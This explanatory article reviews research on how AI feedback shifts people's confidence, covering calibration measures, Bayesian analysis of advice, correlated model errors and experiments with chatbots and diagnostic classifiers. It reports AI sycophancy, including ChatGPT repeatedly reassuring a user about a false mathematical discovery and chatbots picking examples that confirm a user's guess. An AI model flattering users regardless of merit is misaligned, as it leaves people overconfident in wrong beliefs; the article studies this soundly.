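# How AI feedback changes people's confidence in their own beliefs

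## What is well-calibrated confidence, and how is it measured?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT to check their ideas, settle their doubts and comment on their work, and the reply often changes how confident they are. Psychologists and computer scientists study this change in experiments. They ask people how sure they are of a belief or an answer, let an AI system respond, and compare people's confidence afterwards with the facts, where these are known.

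The case of Allan Brooks illustrates why confidence needs to be compared with the facts. In May 2025 Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto who had not finished high school, asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi. Over the next three weeks and 300 hours of conversation, he came to believe that he had discovered a formula that could take down the internet. He had doubts throughout and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, but ChatGPT reassured him every time, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. He then described the discovery to Google's chatbot Gemini, which put the chance that it was true near 0%, and he stopped believing it. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, quotes OpenAI's reply that Brooks had used an earlier version of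 ChatGPT and that the company has since improved how it responds to people in distress.

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave a 60-year-old conjecture to a newer ChatGPT model in a single prompt. He got back what looked to him like a correct solution, and it was correct. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, the raw proof was poorly written, and experts had to sift through it to understand it. Both men were amateurs with a ChatGPT answer that looked like a mathematical discovery, and neither could have known from how sure he felt whether the answer was right. A rise in confidence is an improvement when the belief deserves more confidence than the person gave it before, and a loss when it does not.

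### Confidence, calibration and sensitivity

Confidence here means how likely a person thinks it is that one of their beliefs or answers is right, usually given as a percentage. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. In the standard example, given in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a perfectly calibrated person who reports 70% confidence across a set of judgments is correct about 70% of the time. Because calibration is a property of a set of answers, nobody could tell from Brooks's one wrong formula whether he is generally a good judge of his own ideas.

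People are overconfident when their average confidence is higher than the share of answers they get right, and underconfident when it is lower. The usual score, also used in *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, is mean confidence minus mean accuracy. A related error, overestimation, is believing that one scored higher on a task than one did. Researchers measure it with a single question at the end, asking people how many answers they think they got right. *The Illusion of Knowing in Metacognitive Monitoring* distinguishes overconfidence and overestimation from overplacement, which is ranking oneself too high among other people. Someone can guess their own score correctly and still rank themselves too high because they think everybody else did worse.

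None of these scores measures sensitivity, which is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. People with high sensitivity can use their confidence to decide which answers to check again. One way to measure it is to calculate the probability that a randomly chosen right answer from that person has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

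The measures can give very different results, as with three imaginary people who each answer ten questions and get six right. Person A says 60% every time. Person B says 90% on the six right answers and 30% on the four wrong ones. Person C, an example from *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), says 90% when right and 80% when wrong.

| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence | Sensitivity | Brier score |
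|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Person B | 66% | 60% | 6 points | 1 | 0.042 |
| Person C | 86% | 60% | 26 points | 1 | 0.262 |

The last column holds the Brier score, a measure of error that combines calibration and sensitivity:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − c)²

Here f is the confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and N is the number of answers. A lower score is better. Each of Person A's six right answers scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each of the four wrong ones scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, for an average of 0.24. Person B scores only 0.01 for a right answer and 0.09 for a wrong one.

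So the perfectly calibrated Person A does far worse than the slightly overconfident Person B. Fleming and Lau's decomposition of the Brier score explains why. The score equals the unavoidable variance of the outcomes (0.24 for all three people, since all got 60% right), plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for giving right and wrong answers different confidence levels. Person A has no penalty and no credit. Person B gets the full credit of 0.24 and has a penalty of 0.042. Person C gets the same credit but has a penalty of 0.262, which makes the score slightly worse than saying 60% for every answer.

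A calibration curve shows the same information as a picture. Researchers group the answers by stated confidence, plot confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis, and compare the points with the diagonal, where the two are equal. A point below the diagonal, such as 70% confidence with 50% right, indicates overconfidence. The curve also shows differences between confidence levels that an average hides. Person B is underconfident at the 90% level, where every answer was right, and overconfident at the 30% level, where none was. But a curve requires a lot of data. *Russian Norms for 500 General-Knowledge Questions* cites a recommendation of 200 data points for each confidence level, so most experiments have to pool answers from many people.

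Sensitivity tends to rise when a task gets easier, even if people have become no better at judging themselves. This matters a good deal for research on AI. Psychologists try to correct for it with a measure called meta-d′ (pronounced "meta d prime"), which builds on d′, a measure of how well a person tells the right option from the wrong one. Meta-d′ is the d′ that a person with perfect insight into their own evidence would need to produce the observed pattern of confidence ratings. If meta-d′ is 70% of the actual d′, then 30% of the evidence behind the answers was lost when people rated their confidence. Fleming and Lau call the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ metacognitive efficiency.

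The correction is imperfect. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on large existing datasets and found none that had every desirable property; many still depended strongly on task performance. The measures are also noisy in small samples. When Rahnev corrupted 2% of the confidence ratings, scores fell by an average of about one standard deviation with 400 trials per batch, but by only a third of a standard deviation with 50. An AI experiment that asks each participant twenty questions can therefore provide some information about self-insight in groups, but very little about any one person's.

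### Opinions without an answer key

Much of what people discuss with chatbots has no known right answer, such as whether a tax is fair or whether a friend behaved badly. For these questions, researchers measure certainty, meaning how sure a person is of their opinion, and extremity, meaning how far the opinion lies from the neutral point of the scale. The two can vary independently. A voter may be certain of a moderate position, or lean strongly to one side while admitting to knowing little about the issue. Some questionnaires combine the two measures in one scale that runs from "sure of A" to "sure of B". Fleming and Lau point out that greater confidence on such a scale shows up as more use of the two ends.

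If people become more certain or extreme in their views after a chat with an AI, that is evidence the chat influenced them. It doesn't show that they are overconfident, because there are no correct answers to compare their views against.

### How help can raise accuracy and overconfidence together

Suppose people working alone get 50% of a set of questions right and report 55% confidence on average. With an assistant, they get 70% right and report 85% confidence. Their accuracy has risen by 20 points and their confidence by 30, so their overconfidence has tripled from 5 points to 15. If everyone reports the average confidence on every question, their Brier score still improves, from about 0.25 to about 0.23, because the gain in right answers outweighs the poorer calibration.

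Whether they are better off depends on what they do next. Someone who just hands in the answers benefits, but someone who skips a check because an 85% chance of being right seems good enough will be wrong 30% of the time, twice as often as they expect. A report that AI "improved" or "harmed" people's judgment is hard to interpret without knowing which of these quantities the researchers measured.

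### What the main experiments can show

The simplest design measures confidence before and after a chat. It captures belief updating, which is a change in a belief, or in confidence in it, after new information. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), for instance, asked participants to choose an answer and rate their confidence on a slider from 0% to 100%. It analyzed the change in confidence separately from whether the attempt to persuade them succeeded. Comparing each person's ratings with their own earlier ones makes small shifts visible. But people may change their rating after thinking about a question for another ten minutes, even without AI, and someone who starts at 95% has much more room to fall than to rise. The design therefore needs a comparison group that does the same thing without the chatbot.

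Some experiments randomly give some participants an AI assistant and others none. They measure the total effect of having the tool, which is what an employer or a school would want to know. They don't show whether that effect comes from the information in the replies, their tone, their polish or the effort saved. It is also unclear what participants are judging when they rate "their" performance. Koch observes that a novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's because part of the competence lies in the system. That novice may judge the joint work accurately but misjudge how well they would do alone, so whether they count as overconfident depends on how the question is worded. For the same reason, many experiments record reliance, meaning whether participants adopt the AI's answer. Reliance is appropriate when the AI is right and misplaced when it is wrong.

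To isolate the effect of agreement, studies of sycophancy (an assistant's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user regardless of merit) usually instruct one version of a chatbot to side with the user and another to stay neutral or push back. If confidence ends at 75% after an agreeing chatbot and 65% after a critical one, the 10-point gap could mean that agreement raised confidence, that criticism lowered it, or both. To find out, the experiment needs a control group that doesn't chat at all, and ideally also a default chatbot that isn't told to be more or less agreeable than usual. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compares both a baseline chatbot and a more sycophantic one with a control group. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compares an objective persona, a baseline one and two degrees of sycophancy, and measures opinion change and confidence separately.

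### How confident people are without AI

People misjudge their own accuracy even without AI, so any effect of AI has to be compared with that baseline. Before its main experiment, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* gave its questions to 90 undergraduates who had no assistant. They got 47% right and reported 64.3% confidence, an overconfidence of about 17 points. A survey on farming facts in Germany, *Do opinion leaders know more?*, classed 1,045 of 2,022 respondents as overconfident, 579 as underconfident and only 398 as acceptably calibrated. With nine statements per person, some of this spread must be luck. Still, about 70% of the respondents believed they had done better than at least half of the population.

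Whether people overestimate or underestimate their performance depends on the task. In *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test*, participants solved three puzzles that each suggest a tempting wrong answer. On average, they guessed that they had 2.41 right when they had 1.86. On ten general-knowledge questions, the same people guessed too low, 5.92 against an actual 6.64. They scored about equally well on the two tests in percentage terms, so difficulty cannot explain the difference. People probably overestimated their scores on the puzzles because the wrong answers felt obviously right.

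People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. Psychologists have documented it since the 1970s. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* reports it among nurses judging simulated patients. The nurses' confidence also separated right from wrong judgments less well when the cases were hard. The calibration curves in *Normative study of 500 general-knowledge of true-false questions for Russian young adults* show the effect too. However, *From a Measure of Confidence* mentions that it may partly come from how researchers select their questions. If a quiz contains more misleading items than daily life does, people whose hunches are usually right will look overconfident.

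The hard-easy effect implies that AI help should reduce overconfidence when it makes hard questions easier. If overconfidence grows while accuracy rises, as in the example above, something besides difficulty is affecting people's confidence.

### The dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect

The best-known claim about self-judgment is that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported this pattern, now called the Dunning-Kruger effect, in 1999. On their 20-question logic test, according to PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023), the lowest-scoring quarter of students averaged 10 right answers and the top quarter 17, and both groups guessed about 14. The gap looked larger when students compared themselves with others, as those around the 12th percentile placed themselves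 at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that the skills needed to solve a problem are also needed to notice a wrong answer, so people who lack them make mistakes and fail to notice them.

Critics answer that the pattern can arise even if unskilled people are no worse than others at judging their own ability. One possible cause is regression to the mean. Some students land in the bottom quarter partly through bad luck on the day, so they look overconfident when they guess their usual score. The pattern can also arise if everybody guesses close to a flattering default, such as 14 out of 20, which is far too high for weak students and too low for strong ones. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, point to the limits of the scale, since a person who scored near zero can hardly guess too low.

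McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested the double burden directly. They had 151 students and alumni solve 48 visual puzzles to measure skill, then 90 more, rating their confidence after each. Using separate puzzles to measure skill and self-assessment limits regression to the mean. Weak performers' confidence distinguished right from wrong answers less well, but only as much as their lower scores would predict, so their metacognitive efficiency was no worse. They were also less confident in their individual answers than strong performers were. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the classic effect is a statistical artefact.

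Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) reach a different conclusion in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*, based on two studies with about 4,000 participants each. They model a rational person who combines prior beliefs about their own ability with evidence from each problem. Even if this person knew exactly which answers were right, they would overestimate a low score and underestimate a high one, because the prior pulls every estimate towards the middle. But the model best fitted the data on grammar and logic when it also assumed that low performers were less able to tell whether an answer was correct.

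Both papers find that weak performers have less information about which of their answers are right, but they disagree on whether this causes weak performers to overestimate their performance. That disagreement is unresolved because one paper used visual puzzles and the other used grammar and logic. Neither gives much support to the popular claim that incompetent people are the most sure of themselves. Fleming and Lau add that a single guess at one's total score, the kind of measure Kruger and Dunning used, cannot distinguish a general tendency to rate oneself highly from an inability to recognize one's errors.

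The common claim that AI makes the Dunning-Kruger curve steeper has all of these problems, and Koch also considers it too coarse. In a study Koch reviews, ChatGPT users overestimated their scores on a law test, but the difference between weak and strong performers shrank or disappeared.

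## How much should an assistant's agreement raise your confidence?

People who become more confident after using an assistant may be justified. If a friend adds up your restaurant bill separately and gets the same total, you have good reason to trust the total more. How much more depends on how likely your friend was to get that total if it was wrong.

Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of evidence, turns this into a calculation. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a belief is true divided by the probability that it is false. A person who is 60% sure has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. For a belief that is either true or false, the odds form of the rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* derives from the axioms of probability, comes to this:

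odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true, divided by its probability if the belief is false. A ratio above 1 should raise confidence, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of 1 should leave it unchanged. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

All that matters about a piece of evidence is how many times more likely you are to see it if your belief is true than if it is false. In an example from the tutorial *introduction to bayes rule odds form*, a medical test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones. A positive result is exactly as informative as one from a test with rates of 60% and 20%, because both ratios are 3. So an assistant that nearly always agrees with people who are right may still be a poor source of reassurance if it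 also nearly always agrees with people who are wrong.

### An independent adviser and a sycophantic one

Suppose a user is 60% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question and asks an adviser that is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of hers. If she is right, the adviser agrees with her 80% of the time. If she is wrong, it agrees only when it is wrong too, which is 20% of the time. Its agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, which should raise her odds from 1.5 to 6 and her confidence from 60% to 86%. If it disagrees, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4, so her odds should fall to 0.375 and her confidence to 27%.

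Now suppose the adviser is sycophantic. It agrees with the user regardless of merit in 90% of cases and judges as before in the other 10%. If she is right, it agrees with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98. If she is wrong, it agrees with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. The ratio of these probabilities is barely above 1, so agreement now warrants only 61.5% confidence.

| Share of cases in which the adviser agrees regardless | Agrees if the user is right | Agrees if the user is wrong | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Confidence warranted, starting from 60% |
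|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 20% | 4 | 86% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 69% |
| 90% | 98% | 92% | 1.07 | 61.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 | 60% |

Disagreement from the sycophantic adviser is as informative as disagreement from one that always judges. The sycophantic adviser disagrees only in the 10% of cases where it actually judges, so the probability of disagreement is 0.02 if the user is right and 0.08 if the user is wrong. The ratio is again 1/4, and the user's confidence should still drop to 27%.

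A user who mistakes the sycophantic adviser for the independent one will be 86% sure after it agrees, about 24 points more than she should be. Over many questions on which she starts 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, the adviser will agree with her in 95.6% of cases, and her final confidence will average 83%. She ends up overconfident by 23 points even though she started out perfectly calibrated, did the arithmetic correctly, and was wrong only about the adviser.

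Making a flattering adviser more knowledgeable hardly makes its agreement more informative. If the adviser is right 95% of the time when it judges, its agreement warrants 97% confidence when it is independent, but only 62% when it flatters in 90% of cases. A user who mistakes the flattering adviser for an independent one is now 34 points too sure. The flattering adviser's rare objections do become more informative, and one should now lower her confidence to 7%.

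All this assumes that she misjudges how often the adviser flatters. If she knew the rate, she could correct for it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* includes a model in which a rational user discounts for the sycophancy she expects, while a naive user discounts too little.

### Asking again, and asking another model

Allan Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT for a reality check and kept getting the same answer. Repeated answers feel like mounting evidence, and sometimes they are. When evidence is independent, the likelihood ratios multiply. If three independent advisers, each right 80% of the time, all agree with a user, their combined ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises her confidence from 60% to 99%.

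If one adviser makes a judgement and repeats it twice, the first statement takes her confidence to 86%, as before. The repetitions were certain to follow whether her answer was right or wrong, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and she should stay at 86%. If she counts the three statements as independent evidence, she will be 13 points too sure. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many experimental participants fail to correct for this double-counting when signals share a source, although the size of the mistake varies a good deal between people.

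Asking a chatbot the same question twice falls between these extremes, because its answers vary but come from the same model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed runs in which students put hard questions to OpenAI models 50 times each. On graduate-level science questions with four options, gpt-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. Those consistent answers were right 52% of the time, only slightly more often than the model's most common answers across all cases, which were right 48% of the time. Consistency was more informative in a smaller model that had been told to reason step by step. Its most common answer was right 58% of the time overall and 72% of the time when it was highly consistent.

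Reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, make fewer mistakes but are more likely to repeat the ones they make. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models with reasoning on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on graduate-level science questions, the chance of a match rose from 61% to 74%.

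Consulting a different company's model should help more, since it has different training. It does help, but less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer. Each model was right about 68% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been right 99.99% of the time, and in fact it was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli converts the correlation between the models' errors into a number of independent votes:

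effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two of them, which was 0.391. Nine models come to 2.2 effective votes, and at that correlation adding more models could never raise the total above 2.6. Kohli chose a third of the sentence pairs from those on which human annotators disagreed most, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the models were also worth about two votes on a quite different task, choosing the better of two responses. The problem probably won't go away as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the errors of more accurate models coincide more often.

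Users who consult several models will also see them disagree, which needn't mean anything has gone wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out what to expect from independent advisers. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent about 61% of the time. If the advisers are equally accurate and the user has no prior leaning, each dissenting vote cancels one majority vote, so only the margin matters. When 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time split eight to six, the majority has an 84.5% chance of being right, the same as if the user had consulted only two advisers and they had agreed.

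The user's own judgement is also one of the votes, and it may not be independent of the assistant's, since both may have picked up the same textbook explanation or popular misconception. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model this with an overlap coefficient, the share of the AI's evidence that the user already has. Suppose a user and an equally capable AI start from even odds and each reach 80% confidence in the same answer. Together, their judgements warrant 94% confidence if they share no evidence, 86% if they share half, and 80% if they share all of it, because the AI has then added nothing. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the corresponding mistake as taking agreement for independent corroboration.

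However, people may give an AI's information less weight than it deserves. Kong and colleagues fitted their model to the answers of 643 people who worked on multiple-choice questions with one of two chatbots, and estimated that these people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that Bayes' rule calls for. In the first example, that weighting would move the user from 60% to 69% when the independent adviser agrees, which is 17 points too low. When the sycophantic adviser agrees, 69% is about 7 points too high. General distrust of this kind reduces the harm that flattery can do, but it also removes most of the benefit of good advice.

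### When the assistant picks the evidence

An assistant often offers examples or arguments as well as a yes or no. Even if a user checks them all and finds them correct, they can mislead her if the assistant chose them because they fit her idea.

People do something similar on their own. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told participants that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule, and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would typically try 8-10-12 and hear that it fitted the rule. The actual rule was just "increasing numbers". Trying 1-2-3 would have shown that the suspected rule was too narrow, but few people tested triples that the rule they suspected excluded. Psychologists call this the positive test strategy, which means looking for cases that should occur if one's hypothesis is true.

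Klayman and Ha showed in 1987 that the strategy is close to the best way of gathering information when the thing one is looking for is rare. A mechanic who suspects a particular fault learns more by looking where the fault should show than by inspecting parts at random. The strategy becomes a problem when the hypothesis is a special case of the truth, as "increasing even numbers" is of "increasing numbers". Every positive test then succeeds, whether the rule is the hypothesis or the broader truth, so the results can't distinguish between them.

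Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, ask what happens if a chatbot does the positive testing on the user's behalf. Their model has four steps:

1. The user sees some initial data, d₀, and has a degree of belief p(h | d₀) in each possible rule h.
2. She tells the chatbot one rule, h*. The model assumes that she picks it in proportion to her beliefs, so that a rule she is 60% sure of is the one she names 60% of the time.
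3. The chatbot generates an example, d₁, from the cases that h* would produce. It does so with probability p(d₁ | h*), and the true rule plays no part.
4. She takes d₁ for an ordinary example from the world and updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

To find her average belief in a rule h afterwards, multiply the belief she would hold after each possible example by how often the chatbot produces that example, and add up the results:

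average belief in h = Σ over d₁ of [ p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ over h′ of p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀) ] × [ Σ over h* of p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀) ]

The sum in the denominator is how probable the user thought the example was, and the sum in the last brackets is how often the chatbot actually produces it. These sums are identical except for notation, so they cancel, leaving p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀). Because the probabilities of all possible examples add up to 1, summing over them gives p(h | d₀), the belief she started with. Her average belief therefore stays the same however many times the exchange is repeated.

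Even when the average belief doesn't move, individual users' beliefs do, and that can cause harm. Suppose a user has seen 2-4-6 and gives a 60% probability to the rule "goes up by two" and 40% to "any even numbers". Assume that one in five examples of the second rule also goes up by two. She names "goes up by two", and the chatbot shows her 8-10-12, which fits. An example that goes up by two is certain under her rule and has a 20% chance under the other, a likelihood ratio of 5, so her confidence rises from 60% to 88%. A second such example raises it to 97%, and a third to 99.5%.

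Another user with the same beliefs names "any even numbers". The chatbot will probably soon show her something like 4-18-10, which rules out "goes up by two" and makes her certain of the rule she named. Across a large group, 60% of users move toward near-certainty in "goes up by two" and nearly all the rest toward near-certainty in "any even numbers", so the average belief in "goes up by two" stays at 60%. If users with these beliefs are right about "goes up by two" 60% of the time, those who named it will still be right 60% of the time, but they will now be 99.5% sure.

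A chatbot can instead take its examples from the true rule. If that rule is "any even numbers", four in five examples immediately refute "goes up by two", and the mistaken idea has less than a 1% chance of surviving three rounds. Batista and Griffiths show that with enough such examples, the user's belief converges on the true rule, as long as it is one of the rules the user considers.

Two assumptions carry the argument. The result about averages depends on users naming rules in proportion to their beliefs. If everyone in the example simply named their favourite, everyone would see 8-10-12 and the average would climb to 88%, so in that respect the theorem understates what could happen. The more important assumption is that the user doesn't know about the bias. Somebody who knew that the chatbot selects examples to fit whatever she says would expect a fitting example whether or not she was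 right, and would learn nothing from it and gain no confidence. The user needs no wish to be right and no bias of her own, only a false picture of where the examples come from. (*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) starts from a similarly unsuspecting user in its model of long conversations.)

### The 2-4-6 task with a chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people recruited online, using a variant of Wason's task in which OpenAI's GPT-5.1 supplied the triples. The true rule was that all three numbers are even. Participants first saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be right. They then repeated these steps for two more rounds, each with a new triple. The median participant finished in under six minutes.

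Each participant used one of five versions of the chatbot. The confirming version chose triples that fitted both the true rule and the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 for "increases by 2". The disconfirming version chose triples that fitted the true rule but not the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third version followed a prepared list of random even numbers regardless of what the participant said. The default and agreeable versions had no instructions on how to choose triples. The default version just ran the game, while the agreeable version was instructed to validate participants enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent.

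| Chatbot version | Found the rule | Average change in confidence, first to third round |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Agreeable | 11.8% | published only as a graph |
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The confidence results fit the theory well. People who saw confirming triples grew more confident, people who saw disconfirming ones grew less confident, and the 30-point gap between them is far too large to be chance. The gap was nearly as wide among people who never found the rule, whose confidence rose 10.5 points with confirming triples and fell 15.8 points with disconfirming ones. The default chatbot raised confidence about as much as the confirming one, and an equivalence test put any difference between them at less than about 11 points. Batista and Griffiths conclude that an ordinary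 chatbot behaves much like one told to confirm. They infer this from the similar outcomes, so the default chatbot may have raised confidence in some other way.

A larger share of participants found the rule in the disconfirming version (14.1%) than in the confirming version (8.4%), as predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The experiment therefore doesn't establish that confirming examples hinder discovery more than disconfirming ones do. The default version also had a lower discovery rate than the disconfirming one, but that difference was barely significant on a one-sided test. The convincing difference is between random triples and the default. Random triples led to five times as many discoveries, though this comparison was exploratory. They may have worked best because they rule out many wrong ideas at once. A participant who sees 2-8-14 can switch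 from "increases by 2" to "increasing even numbers", but 40-12-86 rules out both.

Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group, so the people who remained may differ between conditions. But dropout can hardly explain the main result, because even if everyone who left the random group had kept their initial confidence, average confidence there would still have fallen by about 48 points.

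The experiment measured changes in confidence, not how well confidence matched accuracy. A fall of 57 points might be a healthy correction or an overreaction, and because people could revise their guess each round, the last rating often concerned a different rule from the first. The published figures do allow a rough estimate of calibration, however. A group's confidence can't fall by an average of 57 points on a 100-point scale unless it starts at 57 or higher. All groups began with the same triple and chatbots were assigned at random, so the default group presumably started about as high. Its confidence then rose, which would put it above 60% at the end, when only 6% of its members had the rule. The marking was strict, counting "even numbers increasing by 2" as wrong even for participants who had seen nothing that contradicted it. But the theory describes exactly these participants, whose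 guess fitted every example because the chatbot had shown them only examples that fitted.

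## How do an AI's answer and its stated confidence move a person's own confidence?

Much AI advice is simpler than the exchanges in the 2-4-6 task. A program that reads skin images labels a mole benign or malignant, a forecasting tool gives a number, and a chatbot may answer a question in one line, perhaps with a percentage for its confidence. When the AI doesn't argue for its answer in a conversation, researchers can measure how the answer alone and the stated percentage each affect people's confidence.

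### The judge-adviser experiment

Psychologists study advice with judge-adviser experiments. A participant (the judge) answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and then answers again. The difference between the two answers shows how much the advice influenced the judge. If the judge also rates their confidence both times, researchers can measure how the advice changed it.

For numerical estimates, the usual score is the weight on advice:

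weight on advice = (B − A) / (R − A)

Here A is the judge's first estimate, R is the adviser's recommendation and B is the final estimate. If someone guesses that a river is 400 km long, sees an AI's estimate of 600 km and settles on 460 km, they have moved 60 km out of a possible 200, so the weight is 0.3. The weight is 0 if the advice changed nothing and 1 if the judge adopted it completely.

People usually give advice less weight than it deserves, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. If two estimators are independent and equally good, each would do best to move halfway toward the other's estimate, a weight of 0.5. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved their estimates 32% of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice,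 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. People may discount advice because they stay too close to the first number they thought of, or because they know their own reasons but not the adviser's (*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*). In *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, people discounted advice because they were confident in their first answer and also had little trust in the advice.

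People seem to give AI advice about as much weight as advice from human experts. In a forecasting experiment reported in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants gave a weight of 0.41 to advice from a personal AI and 0.44 to advice from a human expert.

The score has two limitations. If seven people out of ten ignore the advice and three adopt it completely, the average weight is 0.3, although nobody moved 30% of the way. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits Soll and Larrick with identifying this problem. The score is also undefined when the adviser's number equals the judge's, because R − A is zero. Yet *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which advice close to a person's own estimate made them more confident even though the estimate hardly moved.

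### Confidence after agreement and after disagreement

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' experiment measured the effects of agreement and disagreement separately. Their 81 participants, most of them under 35, each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, they picked one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A voice presented as an AI then recommended a diagnosis and briefly explained it. The researchers had scripted the recommendations so that four matched the participant's diagnosis and four didn't.

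Agreement raised average confidence from 4.46 to 5.42. Disagreement lowered it only slightly, from 4.42 to 4.34, although participants switched to another diagnosis in 45.7% of these cases. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no detectable difference. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the imbalance as confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. In their view, someone equally sensitive to both kinds of evidence would lose about as much confidence after disagreement as they gain after agreement.

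That doesn't follow, because people who switch are rating a different answer. Suppose the earlier user, who is 60% sure of her answer, consults an independent adviser that is right 80% of the time. If the adviser disagrees, her confidence in her answer should fall to 27%, so she should switch and be 73% sure of the opposite answer. She would then be correct to report more confidence than she started with, even though the adviser contradicted her.

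The results for disagreements fit this account. In the 148 cases where participants switched, they were slightly more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one (+0.24 points). In the 176 cases where they kept their diagnosis, their confidence fell by 0.36 points. This drop is smaller than the gain after agreement, but people who keep an answer are probably those least swayed by the contradiction. Confirmation bias may play some part, but the experiment can't establish how much.

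A rational person's confidence also shouldn't move as far when the AI agrees with her as when it disagrees. If the same user starts out 90% sure, agreement should raise her confidence by 7 points, to 97%, and disagreement should lower it by 21 points, to 69%.

In one study of dermatologists, an AI's disagreement changed their confidence more than its agreement did. Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy*, had twelve dermatologists each classify 100 skin images as melanoma or harmless mole. The doctors later saw the same images with their earlier answer and an image classifier's answer and confidence. When the classifier agreed with them, their average confidence rose from 67.0% to 79.1%. When it disagreed, their average confidence fell from 61.7% to 44.3%.

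The dermatologists switched in 43% of disagreements, about as often as the laypeople in the symptom experiment, so the rate of switching can't explain the different results. The results may differ because the laypeople heard an explanation for each new diagnosis, while the dermatologists saw only a label and a percentage. The dermatologists also knew that the classifier was right about 80% of the time, which made it hard to dismiss when it disagreed with them but still gave them reason to doubt its answers.

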